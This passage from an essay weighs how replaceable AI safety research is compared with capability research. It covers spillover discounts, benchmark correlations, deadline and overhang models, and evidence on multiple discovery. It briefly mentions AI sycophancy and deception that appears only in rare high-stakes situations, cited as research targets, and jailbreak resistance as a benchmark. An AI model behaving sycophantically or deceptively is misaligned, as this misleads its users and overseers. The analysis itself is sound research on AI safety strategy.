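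The model also fits specialists badly. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, said publicly that it struggled to find staff who met its requirements, so someone who takes a job there probably increases its total staff by nearly one person. Experienced safety researchers are also scarce, so they resemble GiveWell's recruits more than they resemble applicants for a junior post.

### Safety work that companies want

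Much of the field produces safety benefits that many people would pay for, contrary to what the incentive asymmetry assumes. A model that ignores instructions, invents facts or gives away private data is hard to sell. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that companies already used human feedback to improve their search, advertising, recommendation and translation systems. Where customers want what a safety team is working on, companies have a reason to develop it themselves, and r_B rises along with r_C.

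Someone who thinks safety work is harder to replace can answer that companies have good reason to fix the failures their customers see, but less reason to continue once the remaining failures are rare or mostly hurt other people. This is a reasonable answer, but it narrows the claim to safety benefits beyond what companies would have paid for, and a team has to show that its own work provides such benefits.

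In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely the measures used in safety research follow general progress in AI. They collected scores on twelve common tests of knowledge and reasoning from 27 base models, which have had only their initial training, and 26 chat models, which have been trained further to follow instructions. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine each model's twelve scores into a single capabilities score. Among the chat models, this score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the test results.

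They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on the capabilities score matched their ranking on safety benchmarks, the standard tests used to measure progress on safety. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are the same, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. They adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, ordinary capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with the capabilities score. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

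| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a stand-in for human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | 33.2% |
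| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly linked to general capabilities, and that many also tracked the computing power used in training. They warned that these benchmarks make it easy to present capability improvements as safety advances, a practice they called safetywashing.

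For the consistency objection, the high correlations mainly affect how much to discount the benefit of safety work. If more capable models already do better on TruthfulQA, companies that build them will raise the score without trying to. A safety team that raises it a little sooner has produced a benefit that ordinary competition would have supplied anyway. The negative correlations give more support to the asymmetry between safety and capabilities work. More capable models were more sycophantic, so there was no reason to expect capability progress alone to fix sycophancy.

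Even if a safety score is highly correlated with capability across models, a safety technique could improve that score without making a model more capable. Among chat models, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. Ren and colleagues accept that it may still isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model. But they say researchers have often ignored rules about holding the model constant, and they recommend a different measure of calibration error that had a correlation with accuracy of only 20.1 per cent.

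A low correlation with capability does not prove that a problem is neglected, either. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability, but companies that want to avoid scandals have a clear reason to work on it. The figures may also change, since the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues advise researchers to reassess benchmarks as training methods change.

### Choosing work with little spillover

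Hendrycks, who worked on both papers, and Mazeika therefore asked safety researchers to measure how much a method improves both its safety goal and general capabilities, for example by testing its effect on a model's accuracy at recognising images. They want research to improve the balance between safety and capabilities. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a system notices inputs unlike those it has seen before. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, but researchers can also improve it without making the models much more accurate. For truthfulness, they recommended working on honesty and calibration rather than accuracy, because better accuracy is a gain in capability.

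Some safety researchers say they must advance capabilities to study the problems of more advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that capabilities research is "obviously not neglected", so safety researchers can let others do it and study the results. Here replaceability is a reason not to do capabilities work, although people usually appeal to it to defend doing that work.

The more cautious suggestion, to avoid spillover altogether, can lead to worse choices. Suppose one project has B = 10, C = 1 and a discount of 0.8 on both, and another has B = 1, no spillover and a discount of 0.2. The first is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and the second 0.8, so a researcher who refused all spillover would pick the less valuable project. The rule is easier to defend as a guard against self-deception. Researchers who like a project tend to overestimate its benefit and assume that others would have caused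 the harm anyway, and they would find it harder to dismiss a measured effect on capabilities than a guess about what rivals would have done.

### Where the asymmetry holds and where it reverses

Safety work is most plausibly harder to replace when it addresses problems that persist as models improve and that customers don't much mind. Sycophancy may be one such problem, because people often like an assistant that agrees with them, although companies have some reason to curb flattery that users find embarrassing. Suppose a team found a cure for sycophancy that also made training cheaper. Many companies are looking for cheaper training and would probably have found similar savings another way, but few would have looked as hard for the cure. Methods for detecting deception that appears only in rare, high-stakes situations may be similarly hard to replace.

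Work on following instructions, answering factual questions or pleasing users is mostly no harder to replace than capabilities work, because companies want these improvements for their own products and often get them from the same changes that make a model more capable. A team might still argue, as Christiano did for RLHF, that its version is better than a company's would have been, but the number of people working on capabilities doesn't support that argument. Companies may well supply much of the benefit of work on resisting jailbreaks too, but this work often has little spillover into capabilities, so the discount on harm hardly matters.

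The asymmetry can also reverse. Suppose a safety team trying to make models more truthful finds an unusual training shortcut that makes them more accurate at a much lower cost. Larger models would soon have been just as truthful, but nobody else was pursuing the shortcut. Others would then have produced most of the project's benefit and little of its harm. The project could therefore do net harm even if its benefit exceeded its harm before discounting both for what others would have done, and the team would do better to keep the shortcut to itself.

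## Whether timing treats safety and capabilities differently

The discounts so far treat replacement as all or nothing, but in research a replacement would usually have done the same work later. If a safety team publishes a method in March and a rival would have published it in August, the team's counterfactual effect is to make the method available five months sooner. The spillover also arrives five months sooner, so timing helps the team's defence only if arriving earlier increases the safety benefit more than it increases the harm.

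### The deadline argument

Safety research may have a deadline that capabilities research lacks. A method for controlling a dangerous AI system is useful only if it is ready when someone builds the system. If the system is built in June 2032, delaying the method from March to August 2031 matters little, but delaying it from March to August 2032 makes it too late. A spillover can also move the deadline. If it leads companies to build the system in May instead of June, every safety researcher has a month less, including those who had nothing to do with the spillover.

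A replaceable spillover might not move the deadline at all. If the team's method makes models 5 per cent more useful and has no other effect, the rival catches up in August and AI is then where it would have been anyway. The deadline moves only if companies use the head start to gain something that outlasts it. Suppose the method brings in money that they spend to make capabilities research go 10 per cent faster. Over five months they make an extra half-month of progress, which they keep after August.

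*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, uses a graph of exponential growth to argue that even a small early gain can move the deadline a long way because progress compounds. A commenter replied that, on an exponential curve, a gain moves the deadline only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. If capabilities double every year, a one-off gain of 3 per cent brings every later level forward by about half a month (12 × log₂(1.03) months), however far away the deadline is. Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound. Another commenter pointed out that early gains might matter more if growth were faster than exponential, but was unsure which model fits AI.

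Now suppose that a safety result is worth 4 units if nobody else would find it before the deadline, and nothing otherwise. Let p be the probability that nobody else would find it in time. The spillover, after allowing for replacement, brings the deadline forward by half a month, and the safety field as a whole gains 1 unit a month, so it loses 0.5. The net value of the team's work is

4p − 0.5,

which is zero when p = 0.125. These numbers are only illustrative. The discount on the benefit, r_B, is 1 − p, so the work does net good unless others were more than 87.5 per cent likely to find the result in time.

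That looks generous to the team, but if the team excuses its spillover on the grounds that a rival was five months behind, the same gap also affects p. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years. Then p, the chance that it falls in the five months between the team's discovery and the rival's, is 5/120, or about 0.04, and the work is worth about −0.33.

A longer head start doesn't rescue a joint finding, because the rival would have been equally late with the spillover. If the head start is h months and capabilities research goes 10 per cent faster throughout, the benefit is 4h/120 and the cost is 0.1h. The net value is

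h(4/120 − 0.1),

which is negative for any h. Like the uniform discount, the length of the head start changes the size of the net effect but not its sign. A nearer deadline can change the sign. If it is equally likely to fall at any time in the next three years, the benefit rises to 4h/36, or about 0.11h, which is slightly more than the cost.

### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is the value of having a result early when others would have found it in time. Other researchers can build on it, or learn that it fails while they still have time to try something else. If this is worth 0.12 units a month, a five-month head start is worth 0.6 in such cases, and the net value becomes 4p + 0.6(1 − p) − 0.5, which is positive even when p is zero. Christiano claimed this kind of benefit for starting RLHF early.

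The model also assumes that companies will use the result, and that delaying AI by a month always does good. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, examined the second assumption in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He compared how fast a delay reduces the risk of losing control of AI with the other risks people face while they wait. For those, he used a yearly risk of 0.75 per cent for an individual's death and 0.1 per cent for an existential catastrophe not caused by AI. He reckoned that even if safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thought this quite easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

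On this view, the harm from losing half a month of safety research depends on how fast safety is improving. If a year of safety work cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, half a month cuts it by about 0.08 of a point. If the field has stalled, bringing AI forward does no harm through lost research time, though it may do harm in other ways. A team cannot easily use this as a defence, because it would have to argue that safety research in general is making no progress.

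### Research that has to be done in order

Some safety researchers defend work that also advances capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, rejected this defence in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) because it does not distinguish research that many people can do at once from research in which each step depends on the one before. In his toy model, aligning AGI (AI with general human-level abilities) takes 1,000 person-years of work. Nine hundred of these divide into five-year pieces that people can work on side by side. The other hundred form four 25-year pieces, which extra people cannot shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, so it makes success impossible even if it also completes all the parallel work.

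Soares thought observing how current models behave was mostly parallel work, while developing new concepts was mostly sequential. He doubted that anyone could have produced general relativity without spending years rethinking the basic ideas, and thought a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation to find a better approach. He concluded that most research defended in this way does more harm than good. He was more favourable to theoretical work on minds and goals, which might also advance capabilities, partly because more of its safety benefit came from sequential progress.

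In a footnote, he applied replaceability to the spillovers. He wrote that mainstream research is less likely to have a large counterfactual effect, because someone else will probably have the same idea a few months or years later. Unusual research is less likely to bring AGI forward, but could bring it forward by a lot. He advised both kinds of researcher to be cautious about publishing.

The two lost years cause failure in his example only because the longest piece takes 25 years and AGI is 26 years away. If AGI were forty years away, researchers would have time to spare, and if it were twenty years away, they would fail anyway. When nobody knows the date, how much a two-year loss raises the chance of failure depends on how likely AGI is to arrive between 25 and 27 years from now.

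Finding a safety result early is also more valuable when research is sequential. If the result is the first step in a long chain, finding it five months sooner lets researchers start every later step five months sooner, even if a rival would have found it decades before the deadline. A safety team working on such a step can admit it was replaceable and still claim a large benefit. But it would have to show that other researchers were waiting for the result, which is harder to do for another study of chatbot behavior.

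A commenter under *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that the same distinction applies to capabilities. If building AGI also requires steps in a fixed order, a spillover matters mainly when it speeds up one of those steps, and a team that contributes only to the parallel work does less harm. The commenter suspected that Soares believed few such steps remained. In that case, more people and money can speed up most of the work, so a method that attracts investment could bring AGI forward even if the method contains no deep insight.

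Other commenters doubted that alignment needs so much sequential work. One noted that engineering work can usually be divided well among many people, as the rapid development of technology in wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem, and that many engineers could help only after someone had worked out what to build. Another commenter thought practical methods without a complete theory might be enough to align AI of roughly human ability, which could then help align its successors. That would work only if each generation of methods was ready before companies built the next generation of AI, so researchers would face a series of deadlines instead of one.

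AI systems that do research may make the sequential part more important. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the means of dividing the work and combining the results. Inputs have usually been scarcer, but that could change if AI agents make research labour abundant. Safety researchers might then finish the parallel work quickly and still lack time for the sequential work, although fast AI systems might also shorten the sequential steps. Carlsmith argues that even if AI systems do most alignment research, how much time they have still matters.

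The philosopher Toby Ord had already given reasons to do some of the work later in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. Someone who spends a decade on a specific problem may find that it was the wrong one, that better tools would have made it easier, or that the work "would have been done anyway". He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time would have less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later. But he thought earlier was better for changing a field's direction, training people and recruiting others.

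Ord counted sequential research as another reason to start early, but the one he was least certain of. Examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, far less than the 25 years in Soares's model. If Ord's lower figure is right, losing a few months matters little while the deadline is decades away and a lot when it is close. When he wrote in 2014, a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date by which human-level AI would be as likely as not. As the deadline approaches, researchers can see more clearly what they need to solve, and rivals have less time to solve it in their place. Both make a safety result more valuable now than it would have been in 2014.

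### Whether delayed progress arrives in a burst

Christiano argued that holding back a capability saves less time than it seems to, because the delayed progress may build up as an "overhang" and arrive later in a burst. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that if nobody used RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Spending would also rise abruptly, since companies can increase it quickly from a low level. He would much rather the training runs for AI powerful enough to transform society cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He also expected most of the effective safety work to come late, when researchers could study systems that were close to dangerous.

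Replying to Conjecture, he gave rough numbers for the argument. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because people would still need time to improve computers, train researchers and build products. Safety researchers would lose a year now and get half a year back later. If a later year were worth twice as much to them, the gain would offset the loss.

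In the deadline model, a spillover that advances AI by one month now would bring the deadline forward by half a month. The field loses a month of early work, worth 1 unit, and regains half a month of late work. If late months are worth no more than early ones, the loss is 0.5, as before, and the team needs p to exceed 0.125. If they are worth one and a half times as much, the loss is 0.25 and p must exceed only 0.0625. If they are worth twice as much, there is no loss. Christiano, however, thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and that the later slowdown made up for only part of the harm.

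The consistency objection also applies to this argument. Christiano thought that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. If late researchers will achieve so much more, they are also more likely to find whatever an early team found, so p is lower and the early team's benefit is smaller. A team that argues that productive late research reduces the harm from its spillover also has to account for what those researchers would have discovered without it.

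Conjecture objected that removing an overhang means advancing capabilities, which is what the critics wanted to avoid. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique a few years before others did, and once it was widely known, laboratories trained models to use it. Conjecture said this delay had drastically slowed progress, and a commenter asked for evidence. Christiano thought that overlooking something like chain-of-thought was a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow, since the idea is fairly obvious and people can adopt it quickly once they notice it.

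Another commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* wrote that removing an overhang is clearly good only if someone is almost certain to remove it eventually and removing it early doesn't affect anything that happens afterwards. Early removal must not attract extra spending or lead to new ideas, and the overhang must not be the only remaining obstacle to AGI. The release of ChatGPT was not clearly good by this test, since even Christiano accepted that it might have attracted extra investment. But the test is strict, and an early release that fails it might still recover some of the lost time.

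Where the extra time falls also matters. One reader of *A note about differential technological development* cared most about the period between people understanding roughly how AGI will work and the arrival of strongly superhuman AI. The reader guessed that each doubling of that period could be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future. Someone else asked why capabilities work by safety researchers would lengthen the period, since it might bring the end forward as much as the beginning. Christiano's estimate avoids this problem only if the later slowdown happens.

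According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on the computing power that companies use for training leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post drafted in August 2023, gives reasons to doubt that progress could catch up this way. During a pause in large training runs, companies would have less reason to buy chips, hire researchers or improve their tools, so they could not make up all the lost ground at once. The pause would leave safety researchers with less time near the end than they would otherwise have had only if the catch-up took months, or perhaps a year.

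Those objections are weaker against Christiano's argument about RLHF, because withholding one technique does not stop companies from buying chips or hiring researchers. The post accepts that a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause suppressed only a single input. A jump is therefore most plausible when companies can easily add the missing technique, which is also when its discoverer was most replaceable. But lacking such a technique may not have slowed companies much, so they would have less lost time to recover.

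### The cost to everyone else's safety work

Even a small, largely replaceable spillover can take more working time from the safety field than the team that caused it can make up. If it brings the deadline forward by half a month, each of the roughly 1,100 safety staff counted in 2025 loses half a month of work. Together they lose about 46 person-years, which a team of five would need more than nine years to make up. Even a three-day shift, in line with Christiano's guess of "a few days" for his own work, comes to about nine person-years. These figures measure time, not achievement, and one good result may be worth more than 46 ordinary person-years. Time regained near the end could also offset some of the loss.

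The safety team has a good case when the deadline is close and nobody else is likely to find the result before the deadline. It also has a good case when other researchers need the result to begin the next step, even if a rival would have found it in time. If neither condition holds, the fact that a rival was five months behind excuses very little. It suggests that the world would have had the safety benefit in time anyway, and it doesn't show how much progress companies made with a five-month head start.

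## How quickly findings are made again by others

A safety team that estimates its rival is five months behind is usually guessing. It may have heard talk at a conference, or noticed that its idea follows easily from published work, but it can't observe when the rival would have made the finding without its paper. Sociologists and economists have better evidence on how often scientists make the same discovery independently, and on what happens to a field when a leading researcher suddenly dies. There is less evidence on AI, and it comes mostly from well-known cases.

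### Multiple discovery in science

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that science would have reached nearly every discovery without the person who made it. *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) relied on multiple discoveries, in which two or more people or groups make the same finding independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work, gives his example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. He still thought that one genius did the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, so discoveries would come later without the genius.

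Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of researchers are paying attention to the problem. Capabilities and safety researchers share much of their knowledge and many of their tools, since they study the same kinds of model and read many of the same papers. The amount of attention differs wherever companies will pay for one kind of result and not the other. Merton's theory therefore allows r_C to be higher than r_B, but it gives no figures.

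The claim that someone else would have made the same discovery is also hard to test. A discovery with a single discoverer doesn't count against it, because other researchers may have been on their way to the result and stopped when they read about it. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries made independently by more than one person in 1922, and there are longer lists now. But *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research from New Things Under the Sun, points out that such lists show only that multiple discovery is possible, because they don't count the discoveries that only one person made.

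Studies that count simultaneous discoveries find low rates. In 1966, Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had beaten them to a result. Sixty-three per cent said this had happened at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If people were halfway through their projects on average, the chance for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared data bank before publication. Hill and Stein used these deposits to find that two teams had been working on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases between 1999 and 2017. The rate for patents was far lower. Until 2013 the American patent office held a formal procedure when two applicants claimed the same invention, and only about 0.02 per cent of successful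 applications led to one.

Hagstrom's two figures may explain why researchers overestimate how replaceable their work is. Someone will remember the time another researcher published a result first, even after finishing dozens of projects that nobody else was working on.

New Things Under the Sun uses these rates to estimate how often someone else would eventually make a discovery that its discoverer had missed. If the chance is h in any one year, the chance that somebody has made it after t years is

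1 − (1 − h)ᵗ.

The table applies this formula to three values of h. New Things Under the Sun uses 10 per cent as an illustrative figure for an important idea.

| Chance per year | Within five months | Within five years | Within twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (typical finding) | 1% | 12% | 40% |
| 10% (important finding) | 4% | 41% | 88% |
| 81% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

A rival has even odds of publishing the same finding within five months only if the yearly chance is about 81 per cent, more than thirty times the 2.5 per cent rate for a typical finding. The yearly rate in machine learning is probably higher than that typical rate, because projects are often shorter than in biology. The counts also miss people who would have made a discovery but read about it first. Even so, a team that says others were months away from its finding is making a very unusual claim, and needs evidence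 about those particular rivals.

Important findings are more replaceable because more people look for them. In the protein data, the most popular cluster of related proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins that two teams had worked on independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. New Things Under the Sun concludes that the most important ideas have a lot of redundancy and the details have very little. Ideas are most easily lost when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people were looking for them.

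A capability spillover could be of either kind. If companies could foresee that a technique would be valuable, many of them were probably looking for it, and r_C is high. If its value surprised everyone, including the safety team, then its later success is poor evidence that anyone else was about to find it. This is a problem for both critics and defenders, because the most damaging spillovers may be the ones nobody foresaw, and a team can hardly take precautions against those.

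Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reached a conclusion closer to Merton's. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same older reference, and found that scientific breakthroughs emerge as multiple discoveries. The distribution of these multiples had a long tail, contrary to the simple Poisson model they attribute to Merton, so an average rate is a poor predictor for any particular discovery. Their test is looser than the one for proteins, because two papers can displace the same older work without containing the same finding. For capability spillovers, a loose test may be better, since a company needs only something that does the same job.

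### When a leading researcher dies

Some of the best evidence on whether anyone replaces a scientist comes from sudden deaths. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active in research. Across 5,267 pairs of an eminent scientist and a collaborator, it compared changes in the collaborators' output with changes in the output of similar scientists whose eminent co-authors were still alive. After an eminent scientist died, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

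Azoulay and colleagues found that collaborators did not suffer more when their star was well connected to the main American funder of medical research. They should have if they had mainly lost a useful contact. The fall was steeper for people who worked on topics close to the star's, which suggests that they had lost ideas nobody else could supply.

The effect on whole fields was quite different, as total output did not fall after a star scientist died. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared 3,076 small subfields where 452 stars had worked before they died with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars survived. Relative to the comparison group, the number of papers by the dead star's collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers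 to begin with, so the estimate for total output was a rise of 5.2 per cent, though an imprecise one.

The stars look entirely replaceable if we only count papers. But much of the new work came from outsiders who drew on different earlier research, and it was disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The study therefore doesn't show that anyone made the findings the star would have made. It also leaves the star's own papers out of the counts, so the newcomers may not have made up for those. Even if an economist of science could reasonably say that somebody always fills the gap, a safety team could not infer that somebody else would have published its method.

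Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active. If safety research works the same way, a dominant team may be keeping people with better ideas away from its topic, and the discount on its benefit could be greater than 1. But they warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as those where equipment is so expensive that only one or a few large teams can work. Training the largest AI models is that kind of research, though much interpretability work is cheap enough to be more like a medical subfield.

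Wars have separated communities of scientists, making it possible to see whether both sides would make the same discoveries. New Things Under the Sun describes a study of the First World War by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger. The share of citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. If discoveries followed automatically from the state of knowledge, the two sides should have carried on doing similar work.

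During the Cold War, Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, spent twenty years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in America who might have known how to solve it. When he could finally ask a Soviet mathematician, he found that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. Still, it isn't clear that learning of Soviet results changed the quality of American mathematics much. Perhaps the most important ideas had already crossed the border, or mathematicians on both sides had found them.

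### Copying after a demonstration

AI companies catch up with each other much faster than these figures suggest. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that had learned by trial and error to reason at length before answering. About four months later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released their own reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, on the same day. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much computation as training o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. It also describes how a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

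But neither case shows that other groups would have made the finding if the first group had not. Epoch AI compares the effect of a breakthrough to that of the first four-minute mile. After one laboratory succeeds, others know that it is possible and put far more effort into doing the same. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have worked independently of each other, but both had seen o1. The four months between the releases measure how long it takes to copy an idea already shown to work. Finding it unaided might have taken much longer.

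Rivals' work before the announcement is better evidence. In February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, DeepSeek published the trial-and-error training method it later used for R1, having already applied it to mathematics problems. DeepSeek therefore had one of the main parts of a reasoning model and might well have built one without OpenAI's example, though when it would have done so is a guess.

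Fast copying can strengthen the case against a safety team publishing its work. If companies adopt the team's technique within months of reading about it, their gains are part of the harm that publication caused and so increase C. Those gains would increase r_C only if the companies would have found the technique with nothing to copy. A defender therefore can't excuse the harm by pointing to how quickly everyone adopted RLHF after ChatGPT, because that adoption is evidence of the harm.

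Another possible measure is the lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public and private tests, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some of that difference could come from companies hosting open models badly.

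This lag could be shorter than the time it takes to rediscover a method, because companies that build open models can read what the leaders publish, hire their former employees, or train on the answers of the leaders' models (distillation). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude. The lag could also be longer, because a company may understand a method perfectly but lack the chips to use it. Epoch AI notes that even a company that knew everything about a rival's model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

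A copy may also do less harm than the original. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did any economically valuable work with R1, and that it took until the summer of 2026 for open models to become capable of many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated. But the spillover from RLHF was supposed to do harm by increasing revenue and investment, so a rival model that did well on tests but earned little would have caused only part of that harm.

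### Safety methods that several groups found

Safety researchers duplicate each other's work too, as they did with sparse autoencoders in interpretability. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what the model is representing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe the model's internal activity using a few entries at a time from a large dictionary, and many of these entries correspond to recognisable concepts. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published results from this method on language models in September 2023, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs the following month.

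If either group had given up, the field would have had the basic method within weeks, so r_B for each of them was close to 1 on that result. But the groups were not fully independent. Anthropic had suggested this kind of approach in 2022, in work on how models pack many concepts into few neurons, and Lee Sharkey, one of Cunningham's co-authors, had released early results that December. Both groups also pursued the method for the sake of safety. The case is therefore good evidence that one safety team can replace another, but very little evidence of what would have happened if all safety researchers had left the problem alone.

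Activation steering has a more mixed history. The method adds a chosen set of numbers, called a vector, to a model's internal activity as it runs, to push its answers towards, for example, honesty or a more cheerful tone. Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted such vectors in 2022 to control the text a model generates. In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues found a way to get one with little compute by comparing the model's activity on two contrasting prompts. Kenneth Li and colleagues used a related technique to make models more truthful, and Andy Zou and colleagues applied the approach to honesty and several other traits.

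In this case, someone without a particular interest in safety had much of the basic idea first, and the later groups could read about it, so the discount on the basic method is high. The discount is lower for the experiments on honesty, which a researcher interested only in controlling text had less reason to do. In the earlier formula, r_B = p × s_B, p was high but s_B was below 1.

### Joint findings

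RLHF grew out of earlier academic work. In the late 2000s, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had people train a program to play Tetris by telling it when it had done well. Other academics developed programs that learned from people's comparisons between attempts. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made the approach work with much larger neural networks. Anyone could have read the older papers, so Merton's condition about knowledge was probably met years before ChatGPT, though it is less obvious that many people outside safety research were paying attention.

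Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of many tasks written as instructions, is the best evidence that companies had an alternative to RLHF. Google published FLAN in September 2021, and a large research collaboration published T0 a month later. OpenAI announced InstructGPT, its first widely used RLHF model, in January 2022. FLAN and T0 were mainly designed to handle tasks they had not been trained on, and their training used no human preferences. This supports Christiano's claim that imitation learning would have provided much of RLHF's commercial value.

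It is harder to say how much of it. OpenAI's raters preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on the FLAN and T0 data. But OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and the public data contained mostly academic exercises that looked little like customers' requests. A company that had paid for better examples might have closed much of the gap. These substitutes also taught models to follow instructions, so they raise r_B for that benefit as well as r_C.

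Interpretability also has an example of a joint finding. Anthropic's researchers had described parts of language models called induction heads, which look for an earlier appearance of the current text and copy what came after it. In December 2022, a group based mainly at Stanford published H3, a design meant to process long texts with less computation than the standard transformer. The group used small tests of the copying that induction heads do to find out what earlier alternatives to the transformer lacked, then designed H3 to pass them. The Hyena paper, published two months later, used similar tests.

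So a finding from safety-minded research helped people design new architectures. But researchers had tested neural networks on a closely related task, recalling which items were paired, long before anyone described induction heads, and the H3 group used that task too. The group might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's work, in which case r_C was high, but the published paper doesn't show whether they would have.

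Nate Soares warned in 2023 that interpretability research could become dangerous if it succeeded, because people who understood how models work would find it easier to improve them. He still supported the research, but doubted that researchers should always do it in the open. In the same month, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote that they thought there was no general answer to whether such work should be open. They recommended that researchers publish most work widely, but start with a few trusted people when the work had a high potential to advance capabilities.

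Replaceability matters to that advice because keeping a result private prevents a spillover only if others are unlikely to find it soon, and it delays the benefit to other safety researchers in any case. If the rates from biology are anywhere near right for interpretability, keeping an ordinary result private would usually prevent a spillover for years. Secrecy would then be more effective than defenders of publication tend to assume, and they would have less of an excuse when a published result does harm.

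### Which cases people remember

Nearly all of these AI examples are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Methods usually become famous because many people wanted them, and several groups were likely to find such methods. An average of these cases would overstate both r_B and r_C for an ordinary paper. Ogburn and Thomas's list has the same fault.

The bias is probably worse for capabilities. Companies announce when they match a rival's new model, but a company that misses a useful trick has nothing to announce and may not know it missed anything. Chain-of-thought prompting is a known example of a trick that laboratories were slow to notice, and there may be many others that never came to light. Among the recorded cases, people also tend to count copies of o1 as independent discoveries.

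Excluding the copies, the evidence that r_C is higher than r_B is weaker than the difference in commercial incentives would suggest. The two sparse autoencoder groups were weeks apart, closer than any of the capabilities examples here, and neither was seeking revenue. It would help to have a list of safety papers chosen before anyone knew which would matter, and records of what other groups had already tried when each appeared. Laboratories have such records for their own work but seldom publish them.

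### Automated safety research

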